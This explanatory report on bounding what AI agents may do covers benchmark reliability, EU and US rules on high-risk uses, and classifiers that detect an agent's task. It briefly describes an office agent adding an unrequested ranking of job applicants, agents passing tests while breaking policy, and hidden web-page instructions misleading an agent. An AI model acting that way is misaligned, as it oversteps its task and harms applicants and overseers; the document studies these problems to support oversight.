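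Repeating the same tasks adds little evidence about how well a model performs in an occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues took three samples from each model for each public task and had three experts grade each sample. This gives 45 comparisons per model in each occupation, but they cover only five tasks.

The interval reflects only the chance variation in which tasks the benchmark includes. Because researchers rather than the shop's customers wrote those tasks, the real uncertainty is wider, and there is no formula for how much wider.

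### Success on every try

An average score also hides whether the agent succeeds on the same task every time. Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this, written pass^k, which is the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k separate tries at a task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n. With three successes in four tries, there are six ways to pick a pair of tries and three of the pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, which is 1 for k = 2 in this example. That suits a programmer who can run tests and keep the version that works. A customer gets one refund decision and cannot pick the best of several.

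Two agents can both pass 80% of tasks on average but differ in consistency. If Agent A always succeeds on eight of ten kinds of request and always fails on the other two, its pass^4 (the chance of succeeding on all four attempts at a task, averaged over tasks) is 80%. If Agent B succeeds 80% of the time on every kind, its pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or 41%.

If each customer asks once, both agents fail one customer in five, so the shop can get its complaint rate from the average. If the shop identifies Agent A's two bad kinds of request and leaves them out of the task bound, that agent will rarely fail. No such exclusion will help with Agent B, because its failures aren't confined to particular kinds of request. Repeated success is therefore the better guide for writing a task bound, because it shows whether a bound could improve reliability at all.

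GPT-4o passed 61% of retail tasks on one try and just under 25% on all eight tries. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%, so the agent was much more reliable on some tasks than on others. In banking, Sierra reports that GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of tasks on one try and 20.6%, or 20 of the 97, on all four. Those 20 tasks would be the natural starting point for limiting what the agent does in banking, provided they share something a person can recognise in advance.

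Consistency is of little use by itself, because an agent can fail consistently. *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton, reports each agent's accuracy and a score for how consistent its outcomes are. One agent with 32% accuracy had a consistency score of 0.69, the second highest of 13, while another with 65% accuracy had the lowest, 0.31.

### Faulty tests

Those Princeton results cover only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks, because the others had faults. Some had wrong answer keys, descriptions that allowed several answers, or dates that had already passed. In some, an agent could pass only by breaking the airline's policy, for instance by cancelling a flight that the policy forbids cancelling. Removing the faulty tasks makes the test sounder but less precise, and the leading agent's score of 83% has an uncertainty interval of about 65% to 93%.

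The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had people read the conversations and found that customer errors ruled out success in 13% of airline conversations, 12% of retail ones and 6% of telecom ones. Shi and colleagues found only 4 such cases in 194 banking conversations.

OpenAI's 2026 audits show how common these problems are in coding, the best-tested class of all. In SWE-bench Verified, a model tries to fix reported faults in real software projects, and tests are then run on the result. OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is at least 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark, with the other 362 unaudited. OpenAI also estimated that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken. If all of those rejected correct work, a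 perfect agent would score about 70%, and a higher score would be a reason for suspicion.

Flaws of this kind make agents look worse than they are, but other flaws make them look better, and a drafter can't assume that the two cancel out. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench Verified problems during training. In December 2025 the maintainers of *TAU-bench Airline*, another Princeton leaderboard, removed an agent's results because its set-up files contained examples from the test.

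Even a sound test can measure less than its name suggests. In *τ-bench*, an agent that pays a refund without asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but still passes, because the final database is right. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, found that even GPT-5 broke stated security and safety rules in 20% of its τ² runs. GPT-4o answered all of Diao and colleagues' customer-conversation questions correctly when given the rules the tasks were supposed to test, but it still answered 96% correctly without them, so its perfect score is poor evidence that it reads the rules.

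### The agent that took the test

An agent consists of a model and a surrounding program that gives the model its instructions and carries out its tool calls. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on the 50 airline tasks with the same general-purpose program, and scores ranged from 10% for DeepSeek R1 to 54% for Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 scored 16%, but Barres and colleagues measured 56% for it on airline tasks using their own program. They also corrected some of the tasks, so the program may not account for the whole 40-point difference. Still, labeling either score only "GPT-4.1, airline" would omit differences in the test setup that greatly affected the result.

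Scores within a domain also depend on the model's settings and tools. In banking, GPT-5.2 scored 25.5% with a high level of reasoning and 11.6% with none. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 24.7% when it could search the bank's documents with a command line and 17.8% with only keyword search. In telecom, GPT-4.1 scored 18 points higher and o4-mini 25 points higher when they could operate the customer's phone themselves.

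Scores change most when agents move from text to phone calls. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the 2026 version of the benchmark, adds spoken conversations with accents, background noise and interruptions. Voice agents completed 26% to 38% of tasks in these conditions, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before they answer. Many failures began when an agent misheard a name or email address and could not confirm who was calling. If a shop tested its agent in a chat window and then connected it to a phone line, the agent would still be doing customer service in the same industry under the same policy, but the shop would not have tested how well it handles calls.

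### Why a coding score need not cover coding

SWE-bench measures only the repair of reported faults in existing projects that have tests. Developers also start new applications, review each other's changes, move data between systems and release software to customers, which has the most immediate consequences of these activities. A high score on repairs makes success at the others more plausible but doesn't measure it.

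Cai and colleagues use an ontology in which narrower activities inherit properties from broader ones. They also assume that if AI is applicable to most of the narrower activities within a broad one, it is probably applicable to the broad one too. A benchmark that samples only one narrower activity does not meet that condition. A drafter would need scores for most of the narrower activities, or at least for those the agent will do.

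Other benchmarks cover other parts of coding. Among those that Artificial Analysis lists, Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 command-line tasks in software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks in open-source projects and is scored on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change, which is a stricter standard than passing the tests. ITBench tests whether a model can find the cause of a failure in a cluster of servers. Nobody has shown that a model's score on one predicts its score on the others closely enough for a single "coding" figure to represent them all. It is therefore sensible to write the bound in the benchmark's terms, such as "fixing reported faults in projects that have tests", and to widen it when there is evidence for another part of coding.

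### A checklist for domain scores

The drafter can ask these questions about a published score in order and stop at the first answer that gives a reason to reject the score.

1. Do the tasks match the bound? Read twenty of them, ignoring the domain's name. If the bound permits work that none of the tasks contains, narrow the bound or treat that work as untested.
2. Do the tasks include the worst action that the agent's tools allow? If the agent can pay money out and no task involves paying, the score is not evidence about payments.
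3. What counts as a pass? Look for agents that pass after breaking a rule on the way, and for a record of how serious the failures were.
4. How many different tasks are there? Calculate the interval from that number, without counting repeats, and use its lower end. Reject the score if the lower end is below the success rate that the bound requires.
5. Did the agent repeat each task? Ask for pass^4 at least, and for a list of the tasks that it sometimes failed.
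6. Has anyone outside the benchmark's own team audited it? Use scores from the corrected version, and don't compare them with scores from an earlier one.
7. Could the model have seen the tasks in training, or could its set-up contain them? Prefer tasks that are private or newer than the model.
8. Is it the same agent? Compare the model version, reasoning setting, instructions, tools, search method and channel. Any difference means a new test.
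9. Who ran the test? Trace a score on a collecting site back to the original run, and treat a developer's own figure as a claim to check.

The shop's case for its refund agent fails at the fourth question. A retail score above 80% is good for a benchmark but far below the 99% the shop promised, and even a perfect result on 115 tasks would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 2.6%. No domain in the τ family has the 299 tasks needed to support a 1% limit on failures.

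Low scores are easier to use than high ones. If the best score on banking tasks is 51.3%, a bank can leave unsupervised account changes out of its bound for now, since no plausible fix to the test would raise that score to 99%. The bank should look again when a new model appears, because the telecom score rose from 34% to 99% in about a year. A high retail score gives the shop a reason to pay for 299 test sessions of its own, drawn from its past correspondence, and a drafter who cites the score in the bound should describe it as the reason for running them.

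## Checking a task class against the uses that laws list

Some work carries legal duties even if test sessions show that an agent does it well. Several legal systems already limit software by its use, so a drafter has to compare each task class with the uses those laws list. A shop's refund agent is on none of the lists described here, but an agent that does similar work for a benefits office, deciding who qualifies for a payment, is on several.

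### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, classifies most AI systems by their intended purpose. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines this as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as specified in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, while the deployer is the organisation that uses it at work. Because the provider writes the purpose down before anyone uses the system, it meets the requirement of being stated in advance as well as road type does.

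The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) is the main guide to applying the definition. The Commission published the draft on 19 May, more than three months after the Act's deadline, and took comments until 23 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Some of the European Commission's examples depend on facts that a task class leaves out. An accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering because the law requires it to is acting for itself, so its system falls outside the rules on law enforcement. If the police asked the firm to run the same software for them in a particular case, the system could fall under those rules. A system that assesses companies' creditworthiness from their balance sheets isn't high-risk, but one that assesses individuals is. A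 task label such as "financial analysis" would cover all of these uses.

Having a person check the output doesn't change a system's classification, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. The Commission treats human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, not as a way to avoid that classification.

### Prohibited practices and high-risk areas

Article 5 of the Act prohibits ten practices. They include building facial-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet, and inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Most of these practices could occur in more than one task class. For example, an agent could use manipulative techniques that cause significant harm while selling insurance, answering complaints or teaching a child. A drafter therefore can't rule these practices out by omitting one class, and has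 to exclude them from every class in the bound.

The high-risk uses, by contrast, are in a list, Annex III, which has eight areas:

1. biometrics
2. critical infrastructure
3. education and vocational training
4. employment
5. essential private and public services
6. law enforcement
7. migration, asylum and border control
8. justice and democratic processes

Using an AI system in one of these areas makes it high-risk only if the use matches one of Annex III's 25 entries. The employment area has two entries, one for managing workers and one for recruitment. The recruitment entry covers systems intended to place targeted job advertisements, "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". This entry is broader than an O*NET task statement and much narrower than "human resources". The Commission treats the listed activities as examples, so the entry also covers other ways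 of selecting people.

Providers may sell high-risk systems, but they must manage risks, test the systems, keep documentation and allow for human oversight. Article 9 requires them to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined in advance. A shop that chose its 1% failure limit before testing would already be working this way, although the Act leaves the number to the provider.

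The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, postponed the high-risk rules. One reason was that the technical standards were late. The timetable in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its researchers have since updated, is now:

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
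| Eight original prohibitions | 2 February 2025 |
| Most other rules | 2 August 2026 |
| Two prohibitions added by the Omnibus, on sexual images of people without their consent and on child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk AI in products that already need safety approval | 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027 |

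### The exemption for minor tasks

Article 6(3) exempts a system whose use is listed in Annex III if the system doesn't materially influence a decision. The provider must show that at least one of four conditions holds. The examples below come from the European Commission's draft, and most concern hiring.

| Condition | Exempt | Not exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Confirming a lawyer's bar membership in an official register | Scoring or ranking applicants |
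| Improving finished human work | Making a text that a person has drafted clearer | Replacing a person's decision with a substantially different one |
| Finding patterns in past decisions | Auditing old hiring decisions with anonymised data | Evaluating the recruiters who made the decisions |
| Preparing for an assessment | Turning CVs into a database that recruiters can search | Recommending which candidate to interview |

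Small differences in design can change whether a tool is exempt. A tool that writes a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter supplies is exempt, but one that chooses the qualifications itself is not, because it affects who can get the job.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as health, reliability or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, but predicting who will do a job well is. The audit in the table therefore has to use anonymised data and must not assess individual recruiters.

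Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must write down their reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. An authority that disagrees can order corrections and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

The Commission states that once a system meets one of the exemption's conditions, no further assessment of harm is necessary, even if some risk remains. The exemption therefore depends on the system's role in a decision, not on how much harm its mistakes can do. An agent that books an interview in the wrong time zone makes only a procedural error, but the candidate may lose the job, just as she might if the agent had ranked her last.

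### A recruitment agent

Suppose a company wants one agent to sort job applications, schedule interviews and answer candidates' questions. All three could reasonably belong to a task class called "recruitment support", but the law treats them differently.

| Activity | Is it in Annex III? | Does the exemption apply if the activity stands alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Filing applications by vacancy | Yes | Yes |
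| Ranking applications by suitability | Yes | No |
| Scheduling interviews | Yes | Yes |
| Answering factual questions about the job | Probably not | Probably, if the activity is covered at all |
| Telling a candidate whether to apply | Probably | Probably not |

"Sorting" could mean organising CVs or ranking applicants. The Commission's draft exempts software that organises CVs but treats as high-risk any software that produces a score, a shortlist or a label such as "high fit". This applies even if a recruiter can overrule the ranking. Ranking applicants by suitability is almost certainly profiling, which would rule out the exemption anyway.

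The draft explicitly exempts scheduling, including reminders and requests for a sign-language interpreter. The exemption covers arranging times with people someone else has chosen. If the agent decided whom to invite, or offered slots only to candidates above a certain score, it would be selecting candidates.

The draft's nearest example to answering candidates' questions is an assistant that explains company policies to new employees. It falls outside the recruitment entry because those people already have the job, so the comparison with candidates is imperfect. The salary, the office address and the closing date are facts, and the Commission accepts that tools that only present facts may fall outside the entry. But if a candidate asks whether it is worth applying without a degree and the agent tells her not to bother, it has influenced who applies, and the Commission counts attracting applicants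 as part of recruitment. An agent that scored candidates on the questions they asked would be evaluating them, and one that inferred nervousness from their voices would probably be breaking Article 5.

The agent's provider must also make sure candidates know they are dealing with an AI system. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* that the Omnibus did not postpone this duty for systems that interact directly with people, so the duty has applied since August 2026.

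Combining the activities in one agent removes the exemptions. The Commission assesses linked components as a single system if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, and it expressly includes agents that coordinate linked actions. The company's agent is therefore high-risk as a whole, including its scheduling. Splitting it into three agents that pass results between them wouldn't change this, because the Commission also assesses split designs as a whole. AWS's advice to give each agent one function may still be good engineering, but following it doesn't by itself change the legal position.

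A procedural function keeps its exemption only if it is separable and doesn't contribute to the decision. The company could buy a separate scheduler that receives names a recruiter has approved and returns only appointment times. A drafter could then use "scheduling interviews" as a task class with a light legal burden, while "recruitment support" carries the heaviest burden of any task it includes.

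*Employment Spotlight*, a note for employers from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, offers a simpler test. A system that materially influences a decision about someone's career prospects, livelihood or rights is probably high-risk, and a purely logistical, informational or retrospective one probably isn't. This test works for the clear cases in the table, but it doesn't settle the advice to the candidate without a degree, because the company might call it information and she might call it a rejection.

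### Changing the purpose after sale

Under Article 25, an organisation takes on a provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that that system becomes high-risk. The last case explicitly includes general-purpose systems.

Suppose a recruitment agency buys a writing assistant whose maker has ruled out hiring decisions in all its materials, and configures it to score CVs. The agency is now the provider of a high-risk system and must do the testing and documentation itself. The original maker must normally cooperate, but it need not hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Road rules are roughly similar, in that a garage that altered an automated car to drive itself on country lanes could not rely on the manufacturer's motorway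 approval.

The boundary is unclear because the Commission is still preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, also lists supply-chain responsibilities among the subjects awaiting official guidance.

### Agents with no single purpose

This check requires a stated purpose, and the maker of a general-purpose agent may not have stated one. DLA Piper (2026) reports that companies regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are automatically high-risk because people could use them for anything. Under the European Commission's approach, the answer depends on how the provider presents the tool. If the provider's materials describe the tool as broadly applicable and don't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where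 they are feasible and foreseeable. Ruling them out in one line of the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

This is a good answer to a maker that wants to sell an agent for every use without taking responsibility for any of them. It also gives makers a reason to write task bounds, because consistently excluding hiring, credit and the other listed uses can keep a general tool out of the high-risk category. However, the exclusion only has to be consistent in writing. The agent can still rank job applicants, and the draft guidelines on classification do not require the maker to prevent this.

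The Omnibus uses a stronger test for its two new prohibitions. A provider may not market a system if sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of its design and the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent them. This applies whatever purpose the provider states. Lawmakers could extend the test to the uses in Annex III, but it would be much harder to apply there because a ranked list of names could be of job applicants, suppliers or tennis players, whereas an illegal image is recognisable from the image itself.

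Agents can also end up performing a listed use without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose a company makes an office agent and properly excludes hiring from the agent's permitted uses. A manager then asks the agent to clear the recruitment inbox. The agent files the messages and adds an unrequested note naming the four strongest applicants, and the manager calls those four. The agent has now evaluated job candidates, which is a listed use.

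The European Commission confirms on its help site that the Act's rules apply to agents, but nobody in this example clearly changed the system's purpose. The maker excluded this use, and the manager asked only for a tidy inbox. An authority might decide that the employer changed the purpose by acting on the list, or that the maker's exclusion didn't count because the behaviour was foreseeable. The Act also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use outside the intended purpose that results from foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers must plan for such misuse only if their system is already high-risk. Neither Article 25 nor this category fits well when the agent added the extra step itself. In practice, the employer could protect itself by noticing the ranking before anyone used it, which depends on recognising the task while the agent runs.

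### American lists of decisions

Some American states list decisions instead of purposes. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as the legislature passed it in 2024, covers systems that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision significantly affects someone's access to, or the cost of, education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Like the EU's Act, the bill has an exception for narrow procedural tasks. It also excludes software that answers consumers' questions, if a use policy forbids discriminatory and harmful content and the software isn't a substantial factor in a consequential decision. The legislature later moved the starting date from February to June 2026, and a drafter with customers in Colorado should check for further changes before relying on this wording.

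California's privacy regulator finished its rules on automated decision-making in 2025. They cover decisions about finance and lending, housing, education, employment and health care, and businesses that already use the technology for these decisions have until January 2027 to comply. The rules apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

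The same CV-ranking agent can therefore be high-risk in the EU, covered in Colorado because it is a substantial factor in the hiring decision, and outside California's rules if a recruiter actually reviews each ranking. California's list also omits advertising, while Annex III includes targeted job advertisements. A company operating in all three places can't rely on one law's category as its task class, and the simplest course is to adopt the strictest.

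One advantage of a list of decisions over a list of purposes is that the manager with the recruitment inbox would not have to ask what the agent was for. The manager would only have to ask whether the agent's note was a substantial factor in choosing whom to call, and in this case it was.

### Intended use of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long regulated medical devices by their intended use. Its regulations define intended use as the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the device's label. The FDA can infer that intent from advertising, from the device's design or from how a company distributes the device. A major change in intended use generally requires a new submission to the FDA.

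In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and it specifies the camera. The evidence came from a study of 900 patients at 10 primary-care sites. The software correctly identified 87% of patients with more than mild disease and 90% of those without it.

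This kind of statement of use is much closer to an operational design domain than Annex III is, because it describes the patients and equipment for which results have been measured. A clinic that photographs teenagers with another camera has neither permission nor evidence for that use. The method suits a device that does one thing, and a drafter could copy it for the interview scheduler by naming the calendar system, languages and kinds of appointment used in the tests. It does not suit a general-purpose agent, because the list of populations and equipment would be endless.

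### AI companies' usage policies

AI companies also publish lists of restricted uses. OpenAI's October 2025 *Usage Policies* forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas include employment, education, housing, credit, insurance, medicine, essential government services, migration and law enforcement, so the list overlaps heavily with Annex III of the EU AI Act. The policy permits the use if a person reviews the decision, but under the Act the same system stays high-risk even with that review.

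A company's usage policy applies by contract, so it covers customers in countries with no AI law, and the company can enforce it by closing an account. The company can also change the policy whenever it likes. Anyone drafting a task bound for an agent built on another company's model has to stay within that company's policy, because the bound can't permit what the policy forbids.

### How well the lists work as task bounds

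Every list here except the FDA's is based on who a decision might harm, regardless of whether the system is competent to make it. Annex III would cover a CV-ranking system that never made a mistake but not the shop's refund agent, which could fail one customer in five and stay outside it. This is reasonable for laws that protect people in weak positions, but a drafter can't treat "not high-risk" as "safe to deploy", because a coding agent that deletes a company's customer records usually falls outside Annex III.

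The 25 entries are exhaustive, and most office work falls under none of them. It is also hard to tell during the work if an agent's task falls under an entry, because whether the output "materially influences a decision" depends on what a recruiter does with it afterwards.

The Act considers the better predictors of harm only when lawmakers decide what belongs in Annex III. Article 7 requires the Commission to weigh how autonomously a system acts, what data it uses, whether a person can override it and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. Once a use is listed, these factors no longer affect how each system is classified, except for its influence on the decision, which Article 6(3) takes into account. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add or remove entries, so a bound that cites Annex III should give the date of the text, just as one that cites O*NET should give the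 version.

The lists are most useful for finding sensitive work inside a class with a harmless name:

| Task class | Ordinary work | Use in Annex III that fits the same class |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Paying refunds | Deciding who qualifies for public benefits |
| Data analysis | Forecasting sales | Estimating a person's creditworthiness |
| Web browsing | Comparing suppliers | Searching for job candidates or checking their background |
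| Coding | Fixing reported faults | Reviewing a programmer's work for an annual appraisal |

For each class, the drafter can go through all 25 entries and ask whether the agent's tools and data would let it do that work. A shop's agent that can't see job applications needs no exclusion for hiring. If the agent could do the listed work, the drafter has to choose between accepting the provider's duties and excluding the use. An exclusion should describe the act as well as the area, for example "must not score, rank, shortlist or recommend job applicants, even if a user asks for it". An exclusion that said only "no HR decisions" would not have stopped the note in the manager's inbox, because the agent left the decision to him. The same wording has to appear in the instructions, the contract and the sales material. Removing the agent's access to the recruitment inbox would protect applicants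 better than the wording in any of these.

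## Telling which task an agent is doing

A rule against ranking job applicants has no effect unless a person or program can detect that the agent has started ranking them. An operator has five kinds of evidence about the agent's current task, which become available at different times.

| Evidence | When it is available | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The operator's instructions | Before the session | They describe the job the operator had in mind, which may not be today's request |
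| The user's request | At the start of the session | It states a goal and leaves the steps open |
| The agent's plan | Usually before the first tool call | The agent can depart from it |
| Tool calls | One at a time, just before each one runs | The same call serves many kinds of work |
| Files, accounts and records | When a call names them, or only while a script is running | One file can serve several tasks |

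The same tool call can belong to different tasks. Suppose an agent opens a file called figures.csv and changes 4,200 to 4,800. This is coding if the file holds test data for a program, bookkeeping if it holds a supplier's invoices, and journalism if it holds the numbers behind a newspaper chart. The file name, old text and new text in the tool call are the same in all three cases. A folder called "ledger" would suggest bookkeeping, but programmers who write accounting software have folders with that name too. A plan to "update the figures" would fit all three tasks.

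A user's request usually states the purpose, which the tool call does not, but it leaves out the operations. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes "triage these tickets". The model has to work out a chain of operations from that goal, and no software can check the goal itself. A permission to read files specifies an operation but not its purpose, the relevant documents or who may receive the results.

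The user's request and the agent's actions can also fall into different task categories. If someone asks a chatbot to fix a computer, *Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study, labels the user's goal as resolving computer problems and the chatbot's work as advising others on technology. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) applied nearly the same method to Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat and found an average of 1.68 work activities per conversation in users' goals and 3.26 in the AI's actions. A drafter therefore has to say whether a bound covers the request or the actions. The actions cause the harm, but only the request is available at the start.

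Some tools strongly suggest which task an agent is doing. An agent that calls a tool for grading students, for example, is probably doing education work. Stein (2026), *How are AI agents used?*, covers 177,436 publicly available agent tools, which developers publish in packages called servers. In 84% of the servers, all the tools belonged to one broad field of work. But general-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or run any code, reveal very little about the task, and they made up 14% of the tools and 45% of the downloads. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, and the sample leans towards developers.

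### Declared, inferred and self-reported labels

Someone or something has to turn this evidence into a task label. A person or system can declare the label at the start, a separate classifier can infer it, or the agent can report it.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tests a strict kind of declaration. For each task, researchers supplied a reviewed list of permitted actions and resources, which the model could not write or extend. A service checked each requested action against the list before carrying it out. This avoids classifier mistakes because no classifier has to guess the task, but somebody must prepare a list for each kind of task. A shop could do so by giving its website a "return an item" button that opens a session with only the refund tools.

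A declared label records the task somebody assigned, which may not be the task the agent is doing. For example, a customer with a warranty question may press "return an item" because it is the closest option. Declarations in ordinary language are also hard to enforce. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) calls prompts alone an incomplete security tool and recommends converting them into structured permissions that software can read and people can audit.

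The agent has the most evidence about which task it is doing, since it has the request, the plan and the contents of the files. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes something close to self-reporting, in which a lead agent divides a job among sub-agents and chooses the tools and files each one gets. In its case study, the lead agent had to decide whether a reported boundary change was justified. One sub-agent examined satellite images, another checked survey measurements and a third read the legal definition. After training, the lead agent gave each sub-agent narrower access than before and still completed the task, though a single case can't show how often a lead agent chooses the right access.

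A self-reported label also fails when the agent has misunderstood its task. Hidden instructions in a web page can mislead the agent and so make its report wrong too. The office agent that added a ranking of applicants to a tidy inbox would probably have reported "filing messages". So a report is most useful as a claim to check against the agent's tool calls.

### How often classifiers agree with people

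Inferred labels have the most published measurements, mainly from studies that match chats to O*NET. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Anthropic's researchers read 150 conversations and judged whether Claude had assigned each one an acceptable task. In *Working with AI*, three authors separately marked which work activities fitted each conversation, and the study compared their answers with the classifier's.

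Other researchers used much shorter lists. *When Less Is More* (2026) sorted workplace queries into clearly work-related, weakly work-related, and personal or off-task, and compared its labels with the majority label from three people on 1,000 queries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, sorted conversations into work, coursework and personal use. One author labelled about 50 conversations per country without seeing the classifier's answers.

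Several of these studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters most when a label is rare. Suppose two people each decide that an activity fits 5% of conversations. If they each picked their 5% at random, they would still agree 90.5% of the time, because both would nearly always answer no. If they actually agree 95% of the time, kappa is (0.95 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.47.

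| Source | Labels to choose from | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* | 12 broad groups | 95.3% acceptable |
| The same | 474 middle groups | 91.3% acceptable |
| The same | About 19,500 O*NET tasks | 86% acceptable |
| *When Less Is More* | 3 | kappa 0.815 |
| *How People Use ChatGPT* | 3 | 88%, kappa 0.82 |
| *Working with AI* | 332 work activities | over 90%, kappa 0.34 to 0.53 |
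| Stein | 12 broad groups, for tools | about three quarters |

Anthropic's percentages are the highest, but its test was the most lenient. The reviewers judged labels the model had already chosen, and several labels may be acceptable for one chat, as they were for most of the chats Somerstep and colleagues matched. Anthropic also drew its 150 conversations from those on which users had sent feedback, which it acknowledges probably differ from ordinary use.

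In *Working with AI*, the three people agreed with one another only a little better than the classifier agreed with them, with kappas from 0.41 to 0.58. The study cites a kappa of 0.27 between two people doing a similar task in OpenAI's research. Stein's 14 reviewers, all with advanced degrees in machine learning, reached 0.32 among themselves. When careful people disagree this much, a better model can't solve the problem, because there is often no single right answer. A shorter list of categories with clearer divisions would help more. The two studies with three labels both reached a kappa above 0.8.

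Even with three labels, the mistakes happen near the boundary that a limit on the agent depends on. In *When Less Is More*, most disagreements were between neighbouring categories, such as clearly and weakly work-related. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, the most common error was labelling personal conversations as work, which happened in 15 of 194 cases because people had used professional language. Someone who wants a company's agent to do private work could exploit this by writing the same way.

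### Requests that fit nothing on the list

Recognising a request that belongs to no permitted class is a separate skill, with a longer history in chatbots. A bank's chatbot would sort each message into one of a fixed set of intents, such as "check balance" or "report a lost card". According to *Delegated Authorization for Agents Constrained to Semantic Task-to-Scope Matching* (El Helou, Troiani and colleagues, 2025), traditional systems typically learned from labelled examples or measured how similar a message was to known ones. Either way, the chatbot will give the nearest banking label to a message about the weather unless its designer adds a way to answer "none of these", which is called out-of-scope detection. A simple version rejects a message if its best match scores below a threshold.

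For the shop, messages about the weather are easy to reject, but "Can I get a refund on my income tax?" is harder because it closely resembles a permitted request. A language model should help here because it can read a written description of the permitted class and needs far fewer examples. Longer conversations are still difficult. El Helou and colleagues cite ALMITA, a customer-support test on which leading models did worse in conversations than on single messages.

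The off-task label in *When Less Is More* is a form of out-of-scope detection in a real workplace, and a kappa of 0.815 is a good result. But kappa combines forbidden sessions that the classifier lets through with permitted ones that it stops, and these errors have separate consequences for an operator.

### Sixty-eight alarms, nineteen of them right

Suppose the shop's agent has 1,000 sessions a day, and 20 of them fall outside the permitted class. A classifier catches 95% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. It raises 19 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so only 28% of its alarms are correct. The classifier labels 95% of all sessions correctly, but a program that never raised an alarm would label 98% correctly.

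If b is the share of sessions outside the class (the base rate), s the share of those that the classifier catches and f the share of permitted sessions it wrongly flags, then

share of alarms that are right = sb ÷ [sb + f(1 − b)].

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on the base rate. If 2 sessions in 1,000 fell outside the class, about 4% of the same classifier's alarms would be right, compared with 83% if 200 did. A classifier that works well on a public website, where people ask for all sorts of things, could therefore produce almost nothing but false alarms in an accounts department.

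The shop can raise the score at which the classifier sounds an alarm. The effect can be calculated by assuming that the scores of permitted sessions follow a bell curve and those of outside sessions follow the same curve shifted up by 3.29 standard deviations, the distance that gives the 95% and 5% in the example.

| Permitted sessions flagged | Outside sessions caught, of 20 | Outside sessions missed | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
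|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 0 | 196 | 9% |
| 5% | 19 | 1 | 49 | 28% |
| 1% | 17 | 3 | 10 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 12 | 8 | 1 | 92% |

Moving from 5% to 1% removes 39 false alarms and misses two more outside sessions. This is worthwhile if a missed session does less harm than about 20 needless interruptions, which is probably true when a customer gets help with a school essay but probably not when a customer gets somebody else's address. The shop may therefore want a different threshold for each kind of forbidden work.

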